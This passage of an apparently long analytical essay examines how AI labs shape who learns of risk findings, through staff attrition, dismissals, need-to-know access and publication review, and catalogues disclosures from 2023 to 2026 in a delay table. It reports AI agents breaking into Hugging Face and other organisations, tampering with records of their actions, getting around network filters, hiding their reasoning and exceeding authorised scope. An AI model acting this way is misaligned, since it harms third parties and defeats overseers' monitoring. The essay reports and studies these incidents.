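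An engineer at the lab's Paris office could also go to the press. EU law would protect her if the lab had broken the AI Act, she had reported it to the authorities, and they had taken no appropriate action, usually within three months. She could go to the press at once if she had good reason to think the public was in imminent danger.

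## Hiring, dismissal and restricted access

Contracts and whistleblower laws matter only to someone who already knows of a danger. A lab can also change who knows, because it decides whom to hire and dismiss, which teams to keep and who may see test results. Even if it makes these decisions for ordinary reasons, it may end up with fewer people who would want to disclose a bad result.

### How a workforce becomes more alike

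In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider described how an organisation's staff come to resemble one another, even if no manager plans it. People apply to places that seem to suit them (attraction), the organisation picks the applicants who seem to fit (selection), and people who turn out not to fit leave (attrition).

Suppose a lab has 100 staff, 30 of them safety-motivated. Each year 30% of the safety-motivated staff leave, compared with 10% of the others, and the lab replaces everyone who leaves with someone who isn't safety-motivated. After three years, about ten of the original 30 are left (30 × 0.7³). The last column below shows the result if 30% of the replacements are safety-motivated, as in the original workforce.

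| | Safety-motivated staff, if no replacements are | Safety-motivated staff, if 30% of replacements are |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 |
| After one year | 21 | 26 |
| After two years | 15 | 23 |
| After three years | 10 | 20 |

Even with balanced hiring, the number keeps falling until it settles at 12 or 13. Meanwhile, staff appear to be getting happier, as fewer of them leave each year. If the lab hires no safety-motivated replacements, 16 people leave in the first year but only 13 in the third, because many of those most likely to leave have already gone.

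These changes matter most when few people see a result. If six of the original 100 staff, chosen at random, learn of a bad test result, the chance that at least one is safety-motivated is 89%. The chance falls to 48% when only ten safety-motivated staff are left.

Schneider's theory has mixed support. *Do People Make the Place?* tested attraction on people choosing between job offers from two organisations. The people who chose each organisation differed in their need for achievement, but not in the other needs the study measured. Other research supports the theory better, including some direct evidence that organisations become more uniform over time. A belief that AI could kill everyone may also affect where people want to work much more than a general personality trait does.

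### What has happened at the labs

The departures from OpenAI in 2024 look a lot like the example. If Longterm Wiki's second-hand figures are right, about half of the company's safety researchers left that year, more than twice the yearly rate that SignalFire's data suggest for OpenAI's recruits in general. But 2024 was one unusual year, and the two figures cover different groups and periods.

OpenAI has also closed or reorganised several safety teams. In May 2024 it broke up its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left. In February 2026 it dissolved its mission alignment team and spread safety work across its research and product groups, according to *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026). The original report, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, says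 the team had only seven people, who all moved to other teams. The report's writer discloses having a partner at Anthropic. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quitting within about a week that month.

Five months later OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, and the company merged safety and research under a new vice president, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

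When a team is closed but its members stay at the company, seven people who move to seven product teams may see problems they would have missed in a group of their own. But they may no longer see one another's results, and nobody may be responsible for combining them. A similar gap kept Johns-Manville's clinic doctors from learning of the cancer cases on file at Saranac. A merged safety and research group could avoid that problem because its safety staff would work closely with the people building the model. The risk is that the manager who hears about a bad result is also responsible for getting the model finished.

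Rapid hiring can change a workforce faster than departures do. Nolan reports Zeki's estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI, 152% at Anthropic and 27% at Google DeepMind. If the example lab grew at OpenAI's rate, kept all 30 safety-motivated staff and hired nobody like them, it would have about 765 staff after three years, and the 30 would make up 4% of them. A random group of six staff would then have a 21% chance of including at least one of the 30. But a result known to the whole company would still reach all 30.

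New recruits at a real lab are unlikely to be so uniform. Anthropic had grown very fast for years when roughly one in ten of its employees signed the July letter on slowing AI development, so growth can't have left only a few worried people there. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and then suddenly had to build products for Google. People who join now presumably expect to build products, so fewer of them may object when a product deadline conflicts with research.

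It is hard to tell whether labs favour or avoid applicants who worry about risk, because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were turned down. Anthropic reportedly asks interviewees about giving up the company's AI ambitions for safety, which suggests that it wants people who care about safety. The question may also favour people who trust Anthropic's managers to decide when to stop, and who could therefore be slower to bypass them. OpenAI had tightened its vetting of staff by mid-2025, but apparently to keep out spies.

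### Two disputed dismissals

When a lab dismisses a critic for breaking a rule, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the criticism was the real reason. A lab that wants to get rid of a critic can often find a rule the critic broke, and an employee who broke an important rule can claim that the lab was punishing criticism.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the superalignment team, in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo of the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, but it wasn't clear what they were accused of leaking.

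Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises an interview Aschenbrenner gave two months later. He had written a memo calling OpenAI's protection against foreign theft of its models "egregiously insufficient". After a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, and the company gave him a formal warning. Months later, OpenAI accused him of sharing a document containing sensitive information with outside researchers. He says he had removed anything sensitive, and that the company objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027–2028, although it had already published a similar timeline. He also says OpenAI told him the memo was the reason it fired him instead of giving him another warning.

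OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment, so this account comes mostly from one side. Aschenbrenner wanted tighter security, not more openness. If his account is right, he was punished mainly for telling the board what managers didn't want it to hear. His claim that staff often shared such documents is worth checking, because if OpenAI knew that others did the same and punished only him, the document was probably a pretext.

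OpenAI's firing of Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, in January 2026 is even harder to judge. She had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's “Adult Mode”*, OpenAI says it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Her opposition to the plan doesn't show that it was the reason she was fired. Even if it was, the plan was not a secret finding about a danger, so the case mainly shows what could happen to an executive who disagrees about a product.

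### The three researchers OpenAI fired in October

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers on October 1, 2026, is more closely connected to risk findings. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

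OpenAI had been looking for the source of The Information's September story about Astra's design. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the company suspected the three researchers it fired of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly through disappearing messages. The three deny leaking to The Information or breaking any rules.

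Each describes a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says it had given her that access for recruiting work, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it.

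In a reply reproduced in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI says its investigation found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. It also says that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns and that it keeps most personnel matters private. There can be good legal reasons for that privacy, but outsiders can't check an accusation that OpenAI won't specify. The newsletter thezvi suggests in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Aschenbrenner's case may have influenced OpenAI, because the company looked worse once he could repeat the reason it had given him.

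The researchers' earlier posts partly support OpenAI. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and was glad to be allowed to say so. Balesni had put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. OpenAI hadn't fired them for those posts. But a company can tolerate public warnings and still punish staff for what they tell outside experts, who are best able to check a risk finding.

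The dismissals could also affect people who kept their jobs. In the earlier example, ten staff each had a 2% chance per year of exposing a test result, which gave a 33% chance of a leak over two years. If the lab fired three of them, the chance would fall to 25%. If the other seven became half as willing to speak, it would fall to 13%. Fear among the remaining staff can therefore reduce the chance of a leak as much as the dismissals do, though some may react with anger instead.

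In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Staff who don't know the limits will probably do less than the rules allow. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. With a written rule, it would at least be possible to judge whether that was enough.

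### Need-to-know projects at OpenAI

A lab can also restrict which of its own staff see a result. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", under which only people with clearance for a project may see its code and data or discuss it. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model in 2024, staff had to check that everyone nearby had clearance before discussing it in shared office space. One person told the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The company later let more people see just the parts they needed.

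OpenAI has serious security reasons for this. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI is ramping up security* that US officials had warned the company about industrial espionage, particularly from China. Prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies. In 2026, weeks before the three researchers lost their jobs, police arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms.

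The newspaper's sources said OpenAI sped up its security work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025, but OpenAI said it was not responding to any particular incident. McKay writes in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Tenting can't prevent distillation, since anyone who uses ChatGPT can collect its answers. It makes more sense as protection against people who might copy code or training methods.

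A lab could restrict access to a model's code and design but let all its staff read the safety results, so that they still learn about any dangers. Learning that a model switched off its log in 40 of 1,000 tests doesn't help a competitor much. But the two kinds of information can be hard to separate. If The Information's report on Astra was right, the secret design itself made the model harder to monitor, so staff could hardly explain the danger without revealing something about the design.

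Restricted access also makes it easier to find whoever leaked. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI's security team gives news stories to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, emails and Slack messages. It finds files that contain the published facts and shows who could open them. Suppose a story contains three facts from three files, which 300, 80 and 40 people can open. If only five people can open all three, investigators can start with those five. The method would miss someone who heard the story from a friend, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI has caught anyone with it. Still, someone who knows about it may decide not to leak.

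### Publication review at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's tougher paper reviews and six-month embargoes limit what reaches people outside the company. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab wanted to stop competitors from benefiting from its research, so its main reason was commercial. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was changing its rules so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

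Safety can also be a reason to delay publication, because a paper on how to defeat a product's safeguards can help attackers until the company fixes the problem. Computer security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish. An embargo for this purpose could end as soon as the fix was ready. An embargo meant to protect a commercial lead might last longer, and the lab could have replaced the model by the time it ended.

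A review that blocks papers can mislead readers more than one that delays publication. Suppose a lab's researchers write ten papers that make its products look safe and ten that expose weaknesses. If the reviewers approve nine of the favourable papers and three of the others, 75% of the published papers will be favourable, compared with 50% of those the researchers wrote. Readers could get the wrong impression even if every published paper were accurate.

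Researchers whose paper is blocked know what it said and can tell colleagues, so its findings are harder to keep secret than work that only a small, approved group can see. But they may expect the next version to be approved, and if they hope to publish in six months, they have a reason not to leak now.

### When AI systems do more of the research

All these ways of controlling who knows depend on people doing the research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development. That was Anthropic's own rating, and people still supervised the work, but the share could grow.

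Using AI agents to run tests could mean that fewer people know about a bad result. A researcher who spends a week on a strange test will probably mention it to someone. If an AI agent runs the test and writes a summary, its supervisor may see only an average score, with no mention of the strange result. In the invented lab, suppose 20 people used to run the 1,000 tests and four now supervise agents that run them. The lab would have to trust only those four to keep quiet about the 40 missing logs, and its managers could choose the four.

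The Hugging Face hack shows that the people in charge of automated work may know little about it. METR and Redwood Research could not establish why many of the attacking agents had suddenly stopped. Fortune (2026) reports that they thought OpenAI had probably shut down the agents' tests without realising what the agents were doing. If so, OpenAI's staff ended part of the attack by accident and had no finding to disclose at the time.

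On the other hand, automated work usually leaves records, unlike conversations between researchers. A supervisor who becomes suspicious can search every run and show an outsider the full log instead of describing it from memory. One person with that log could be more convincing than 20 people who had each seen a few odd results. Automated monitoring can also alert someone to an event that nobody was watching, as it did when an OpenAI model got around its network filters in September 2026.

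Automation also hasn't reduced the number of people at the labs so far, as their research staff have grown quickly. If a lab doubles its staff while its agents run ten times as many experiments, it has a fifth as many people per experiment, but twice as many people who might look through the records.

The records' usefulness depends largely on who can read them and how long the lab keeps them. A lab can record who opened each log, which makes copying one risky for employees. If it keeps the logs for years, a court or inspector could find a result that no employee disclosed, as lawyers eventually did with the asbestos companies' papers. If the work is automated and the lab deletes the logs after a month, there may be no witness or document. Logs are least reliable when a model interferes with them, as in the invented lab.

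Even a complete log may be hard to interpret. Korbak says he spent months warning OpenAI that people were losing the ability to see what AI agents were thinking, and he believes the company fired him for it. OpenAI denies this but agrees that labs need to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. If they fail, an engineer could have every record of a model's behaviour and still be unable to show whether it had broken a rule by mistake or on purpose.

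## What has come out of AI labs since 2023, and how

Enough has come out of AI labs since 2023 to compare these arguments with real cases. The cases below are the best-known incidents and decisions, along with the most prominent warnings from staff. They exclude the many bad test results that labs publish themselves in system cards.

### The 2023 break-in at OpenAI

By April 2023 a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from a forum where staff discussed their latest work. Executives told the board, as well as employees at an all-hands meeting that month. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024), executives didn't tell the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They didn't tell law enforcement either, because they believed the hacker was a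 private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The *New York Times* reported the break-in on July 4, 2024, citing two people familiar with it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (2024).

The executives' reasons would be fairly ordinary at most companies, but they are weaker at an AI lab, where a foreign government might want the same designs and could break in the same way. Fortune (2024) reports that the break-in led Leopold Aschenbrenner to write the board a memo about security, which he later blamed for his dismissal. At least one employee therefore took the incident very seriously, but he complained to the board rather than the public.

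This secret is unusual because a whole company knew it. Nobody has published how many people attended the meeting, but suppose it was 400. Over 15 months, they would have kept the secret for a total of 500 person-years. If the chance of exposure in that time was 50%, each person had about a 0.14% chance per year of revealing it. That is three or four times the rate implied by OpenAI's exit agreements, but still very low. Many of the people at the meeting may have thought the break-in too minor to risk their jobs over.

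The story's timing may not be an accident, since it appeared a month after the open letter on the right to warn, whose organisers had just been talking to reporters. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024), several current employees had endorsed that letter anonymously because they feared retaliation. Employees who are afraid to sign a statement of opinion are presumably at least as careful about disclosing facts.

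### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia who had described gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed her messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI suspended the account but did not call the police. Police say that on February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and half-brother, then six people at her former school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself.

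OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Later that month, the *Wall Street Journal* made the employees' earlier discussion public, about eight months after it took place. heise online's *Rampage in Canada* describes the newspaper's sources as people familiar with the matter, and reports that OpenAI then admitted it had noticed the chats. This was a risk finding about a user and about how the company handles threats. It is probably the best example so far of lab staff revealing a specific fact that their employer had kept from the public.

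It is less clear who made the decision. OpenAI said the messages had not shown a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", its standard for calling the police. In 30 lawsuits filed on September 2, people who were at the school allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. WXXI News' *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) quotes one complaint that makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes it but doesn't know it first-hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs was involved in the original decision and denied that public relations had played any part.

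The employees who wanted to call the police first told their superiors, as many whistleblowers in older industries did. When the managers said no, none of the employees seems to have gone to the police alone. Doing so would have meant exposing a customer's private messages on evidence that experienced colleagues disagreed about, and most people who write about violence never commit any. Still, in this case a phone call to an authority could have mattered far more than any newspaper story. The public learned about the case only after it was too late to prevent the harm.

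After the story came out, Canada's justice minister told OpenAI to expect new rules if it didn't change its practices quickly. In April, Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry", and British Columbia's premier called the letter "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). Seven victims' families sued that month, and the province sued in September. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards. Once the staff's discussion was public, OpenAI could no longer suggest that it had seen nothing, which made these demands much harder to answer.

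### Hugging Face told the public first

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face most heavily between July 11 and July 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI, as a worried customer, then asked whether the attacker had reached its data. On July 19, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity on the company's systems. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found, and Hugging Face said it already had. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised only then that this was the attack Hugging Face had disclosed. OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21.

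Tom's Hardware counts ten days between the attack and OpenAI's admission. Hugging Face went without an explanation for roughly that long, but OpenAI didn't keep its role secret for ten days, because it had known for only a day. No employee could have leaked the company's role in the attack on July 15, since apparently nobody at the company knew about it.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research systems more than two months earlier. OpenAI later conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond earlier. An employee who understood those signals in May would have had a serious finding to report, but there is no public evidence that anyone understood them then.

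Hugging Face could report only what had happened to its own computers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for one of its security monitoring tools. OpenAI published this in a technical report on August 26, 36 days after admitting responsibility. The same day, METR and Redwood Research published their analysis, in which they found that the agents had run a large project to tamper with the records of their actions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI had asked the two nonprofits to examine only the events of July 7 to July 13, and that OpenAI omitted the instructions it had given the agents from its own report.

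A victim forced disclosure of the basic fact, and the public then depended on OpenAI for nearly everything else. OpenAI did give the nonprofits about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, which is much more than a company trying to hide the matter would have shared.

### Other break-ins by AI models

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing. In September Google confirmed, after a press report, that Gemini had got into three companies during a test in May.

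It seems unlikely that all these labs would have spoken up within about two months without the Hugging Face attack. Once the attack was public, each lab had reason to search its old test records and to expect the organisations its models had entered to search theirs. Staff may have pushed for disclosure, but a lab could have made the same decision solely out of fear of what the victims would find.

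OpenAI's agents got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10. That was 84 days after the breach, and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI found out about it.

OpenAI disclosed another incident much faster. Its research model got around network filters on September 20, and the company had described this publicly by September 25. By then reporters, senators and outside evaluators were all watching OpenAI closely, so its speed isn't a good guide to how it would behave under less scrutiny.

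### Press reports about unreleased models

Three stories in the autumn concerned models or methods that, as far as anyone knows, had not harmed anyone outside the labs. One was The Information's report in early September on the design of Astra. OpenAI disputed the report, searched for its source and later fired three safety researchers.

On September 28 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is a risk finding, though a vague one. The newspaper could have learned it from worried staff or from executives who wanted people to know that OpenAI was being careful. Unlike most findings, it makes the lab look responsible as well as making the model look dangerous. By early December OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra,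 according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Outsiders therefore waited only about two months for a replacement they could test themselves, but they still cannot test the shelved model.

The November story about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had the most sources of any case here. Mills reported that researchers had found no technical way to control the most advanced models, and that some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and pointed out that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. In their reported replies, neither company denied that models had hidden their reasoning.

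Some insiders had probably been worried for months. IBTimes UK quotes the commentator Andrew Curran, who wrote that attitudes among people he knew at labs had begun to shift in June because of what they saw in internal tests. If he is right, about five months passed before the public learned of that change in any detail. But he was describing only people he knew, and the events of November may have changed how he interpreted those of June.

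### What the warnings revealed

Jacob Coxon most likely announced his resignation from Anthropic on Tuesday, September 8, though sources disagree. Nolan, writing on Wednesday, September 9, dates Coxon's post to Monday. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* gives Tuesday, and TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), also from September 9, dates it to "yesterday". A copy of the post in The Indian Express carries the date September 9, but a post made in San Francisco on the afternoon of September 8 would already show that date in India.

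Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. It did not accuse Anthropic of hiding a danger. Coxon said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, though he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to later. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. His new information was about how his colleagues talk. He said he had heard the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time" inside Anthropic, and that the consensus there was that the next year or two would decide humanity's fate.

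His case counts a little against the idea that shares keep people quiet. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and shares there start to vest after six. Someone who cared mainly about money would have waited until November.

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks supported him while staying at Anthropic. Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence was the most informative thing either of them wrote. He also thought the risk from present models was low, but worried about AI systems that improve themselves. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes him as saying that this was happening faster than Anthropic had expected, though he noted that the company had already said so. Marks wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and cited publicly known break-ins by several developers' models.

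A warning can also change as others repeat it, as Hubinger's reply did. In October Financial Express wrote that Anthropic had warned of a more than 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, but this was Hubinger's personal estimate.

A few days after Coxon's post, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down and said Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators. Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) presents the employees' warnings as context for his call. The warnings may have influenced him, but so may the Hugging Face attack, the July letter and Anthropic's break-ins.

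David Robinson was better placed than Coxon to know what a lab leaves out, because he had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, helped draft the company's framework for handling dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. On October 3 *The Atlantic* published his essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He argued that OpenAI learns by trial and error when it needs "something much closer to perfection the first time", and that labs should run more like nuclear power plants.

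The incidents he cited, the Hugging Face attack and the failed kill switch, were already public. He added that such failures were "typical of the industry", given how fast people work. His experience makes that claim useful, but readers can't check it without a list of the other failures. OpenAI replied, also in general terms, that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to, and it could point to real examples from the previous two months.

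According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson thought he should perhaps have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but found that nearly impossible at the speed OpenAI was moving. On the day Robinson's essay appeared, Geoffrey Irving, who had left both OpenAI and DeepMind years earlier, wrote in *Time* that he put the chance of everyone dying from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Critics object that nobody can verify or disprove such numbers. Because that is largely true, a lab has less to fear from an employee's estimate than from the test result behind it.

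Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind the same month for a different reason. She objected to the company's military work, much of which was already public; the signers of Google's Maven letter had also protested against something known. She said the attention to "rogue" models let managers avoid blame for decisions people were making now. HR NEWS reports in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* that she had stayed for a year to organise colleagues before deciding that petitions weren't enough.

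### Delays and routes

The table uses the date the lab first understood what had happened, if that date is public. It leaves out Kokotajlo's exposure of OpenAI's exit agreements, which was about contracts, and Zarkesh's letter, which added another warning in November.

| What came out | When the lab knew | When the public knew | Delay | How the public first learned | Finding or warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
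| Break-in at OpenAI | By April 2023 | July 4, 2024 | 14–15 months | Newspaper, unnamed sources | Finding |
| OpenAI's concern about the Tumbler Ridge attacker | June 2025 | February 2026 | About 8 months | Newspaper, unnamed sources | Finding |
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | July 20, 2026 | July 16 (attack); July 21 (OpenAI's role) | 1 day | Victim, then the lab | Finding |
| Claude's three break-ins | Unclear; tests from April 2026 | July 30, 2026 | Unclear | The lab | Finding |
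| Astra's design | Unclear | Early September 2026 | Unclear | News site | Disputed finding |
| Gemini's three break-ins | Unclear; test in May 2026 | September 2026 | Unclear | Press report, then the lab | Finding |
| Medicare portal | August 2026 | After September 10, 2026 | At least 10 days | Australian government | Finding |
| OpenAI model gets around network filters | September 20, 2026 | By September 25, 2026 | At most 5 days | The lab | Finding |
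| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Unclear | September 28, 2026 | Unclear | Newspaper | Finding |
| Unreleased models that hide their reasoning | Unclear | November 24, 2026 | Unclear | News site, unnamed sources | Finding in outline, with warnings |
| *A Right to Warn* | Does not apply | June 4, 2024 | Does not apply | Open letter | Warning |
| Coxon, Hubinger and Marks | Does not apply | September 2026 | Does not apply | Social media | Warning |
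| Robinson | Does not apply | October 3, 2026 | Does not apply | Magazine essay | Warning |

Of the ten findings, six first reached the public through the press, two through the lab, one through a victim and one through a government. Meta's admission, if counted, would be a third from a lab. Staff were probably a source for the break-in at OpenAI, the Tumbler Ridge discussion and the November story, and OpenAI evidently believed they were behind the Astra story too. Staff were therefore probably a source for three or four of the ten, and perhaps six if they also tipped off the reporters who wrote about Gemini and GPT-6.1.

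No employee put their name to any of the ten, but Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Robinson all signed their warnings. Each of them must have known things about their lab that the public didn't, so they seem to have withheld roughly what a non-disclosure agreement would cover.

The two findings that took longest to become public probably came from staff. These delays are less discouraging than they look, because reporters and their sources matter most when a lab has decided to say nothing, and those cases were bound to be slower. Without a leak, the public might never have heard about the break-in.

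Whether there is a victim outside the lab makes an even bigger difference. In most of the break-ins by AI models, another organisation had its own records of what happened or could have found them. When a model deceives its testers inside a sealed environment, there is no outside victim to hold such records. The findings in the table closest to this kind of deception are those about Astra, GPT-6.1 and the unreleased models. All three came out through the press, without a published test record.

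### Why these cases can't give a rate of concealment

The table can't show what share of serious findings labs conceal, because it leaves out the ones that are still secret. Mills reported tens of thousands of incidents in September, but most were minor, so that figure isn't the total number of serious findings.

Even a complete list wouldn't show whether labs conceal risk findings, because a lab can fail to disclose a result without concealing it. OpenAI didn't disclose its attack on Hugging Face between July 13 and July 20 only because it didn't know about it. A researcher may also have seen an odd result without realizing it mattered, or put it in a draft system card that the lab hasn't published yet. To call something concealment, an outsider would need evidence that somebody understood the result and decided to withhold it. That evidence exists for the 2023 break-in, where executives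 gave their reasons, but for hardly anything else in the table.

The short delays in 2026 are also misleading because findings with long delays have not come out yet. Suppose labs made 20 serious findings in June 2026, and ten of them come out after one month and ten after two years. By December the public would have seen only the first ten, each with a delay of a month, and might conclude that labs had become very open. The average delay for all 20 would be 12.5 months. If something as well hidden as the 2023 break-in happened in the summer of 2026, the public would probably learn of it in late 2027.

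Reporters have written far more about OpenAI than about Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Eight of the ten findings concern OpenAI, counting the November story, which also concerns Anthropic. This could be because OpenAI has more accidents, but it could equally be because its staff talk more or more reporters call them.

### What anonymous sources hide

The phrase "people familiar with the matter" can describe an engineer who saw the test, a board member, an investor or the company's own press officer. This vagueness usually protects the source well, but it also means readers can't tell how much of what the public knows came from staff.

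In the Tumbler Ridge case, for example, the *Wall Street Journal* cited people familiar with the matter. British Columbia's lawsuit calls these sources OpenAI whistleblowers, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays a story in the *Guardian*. The province has an interest in that description, because whistleblowers make stronger witnesses than people repeating gossip. The description is probably right, since few people outside OpenAI could have known about a discussion among a dozen employees.

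The November story is harder to assess. Mills had more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, some of them outside the two companies. Twenty-five employees who had worked with the models would be much stronger evidence than five employees and 20 friends who had heard about the models from them. Mills attributes some of the fears to people with direct knowledge, so at least part of the evidence is first-hand. She gives no breakdown of her sources, and a precise one could help a lab identify them.

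Staff can also play a part that no story mentions. An engineer might tell a reporter that a model broke into a company, and the lab might then confirm it in a statement when the reporter asks. Or the engineer might warn a friend at the company, which then tells the public. In either case, anyone counting how findings came out would credit the lab or the company and miss the engineer's role.

Readers can also give staff too much credit by assuming that every unnamed source is a brave employee. Executives sometimes brief reporters anonymously because a story suits them. OpenAI searched employees' communications after the Astra story, so sources who are employees now have even more reason to stay unnamed.
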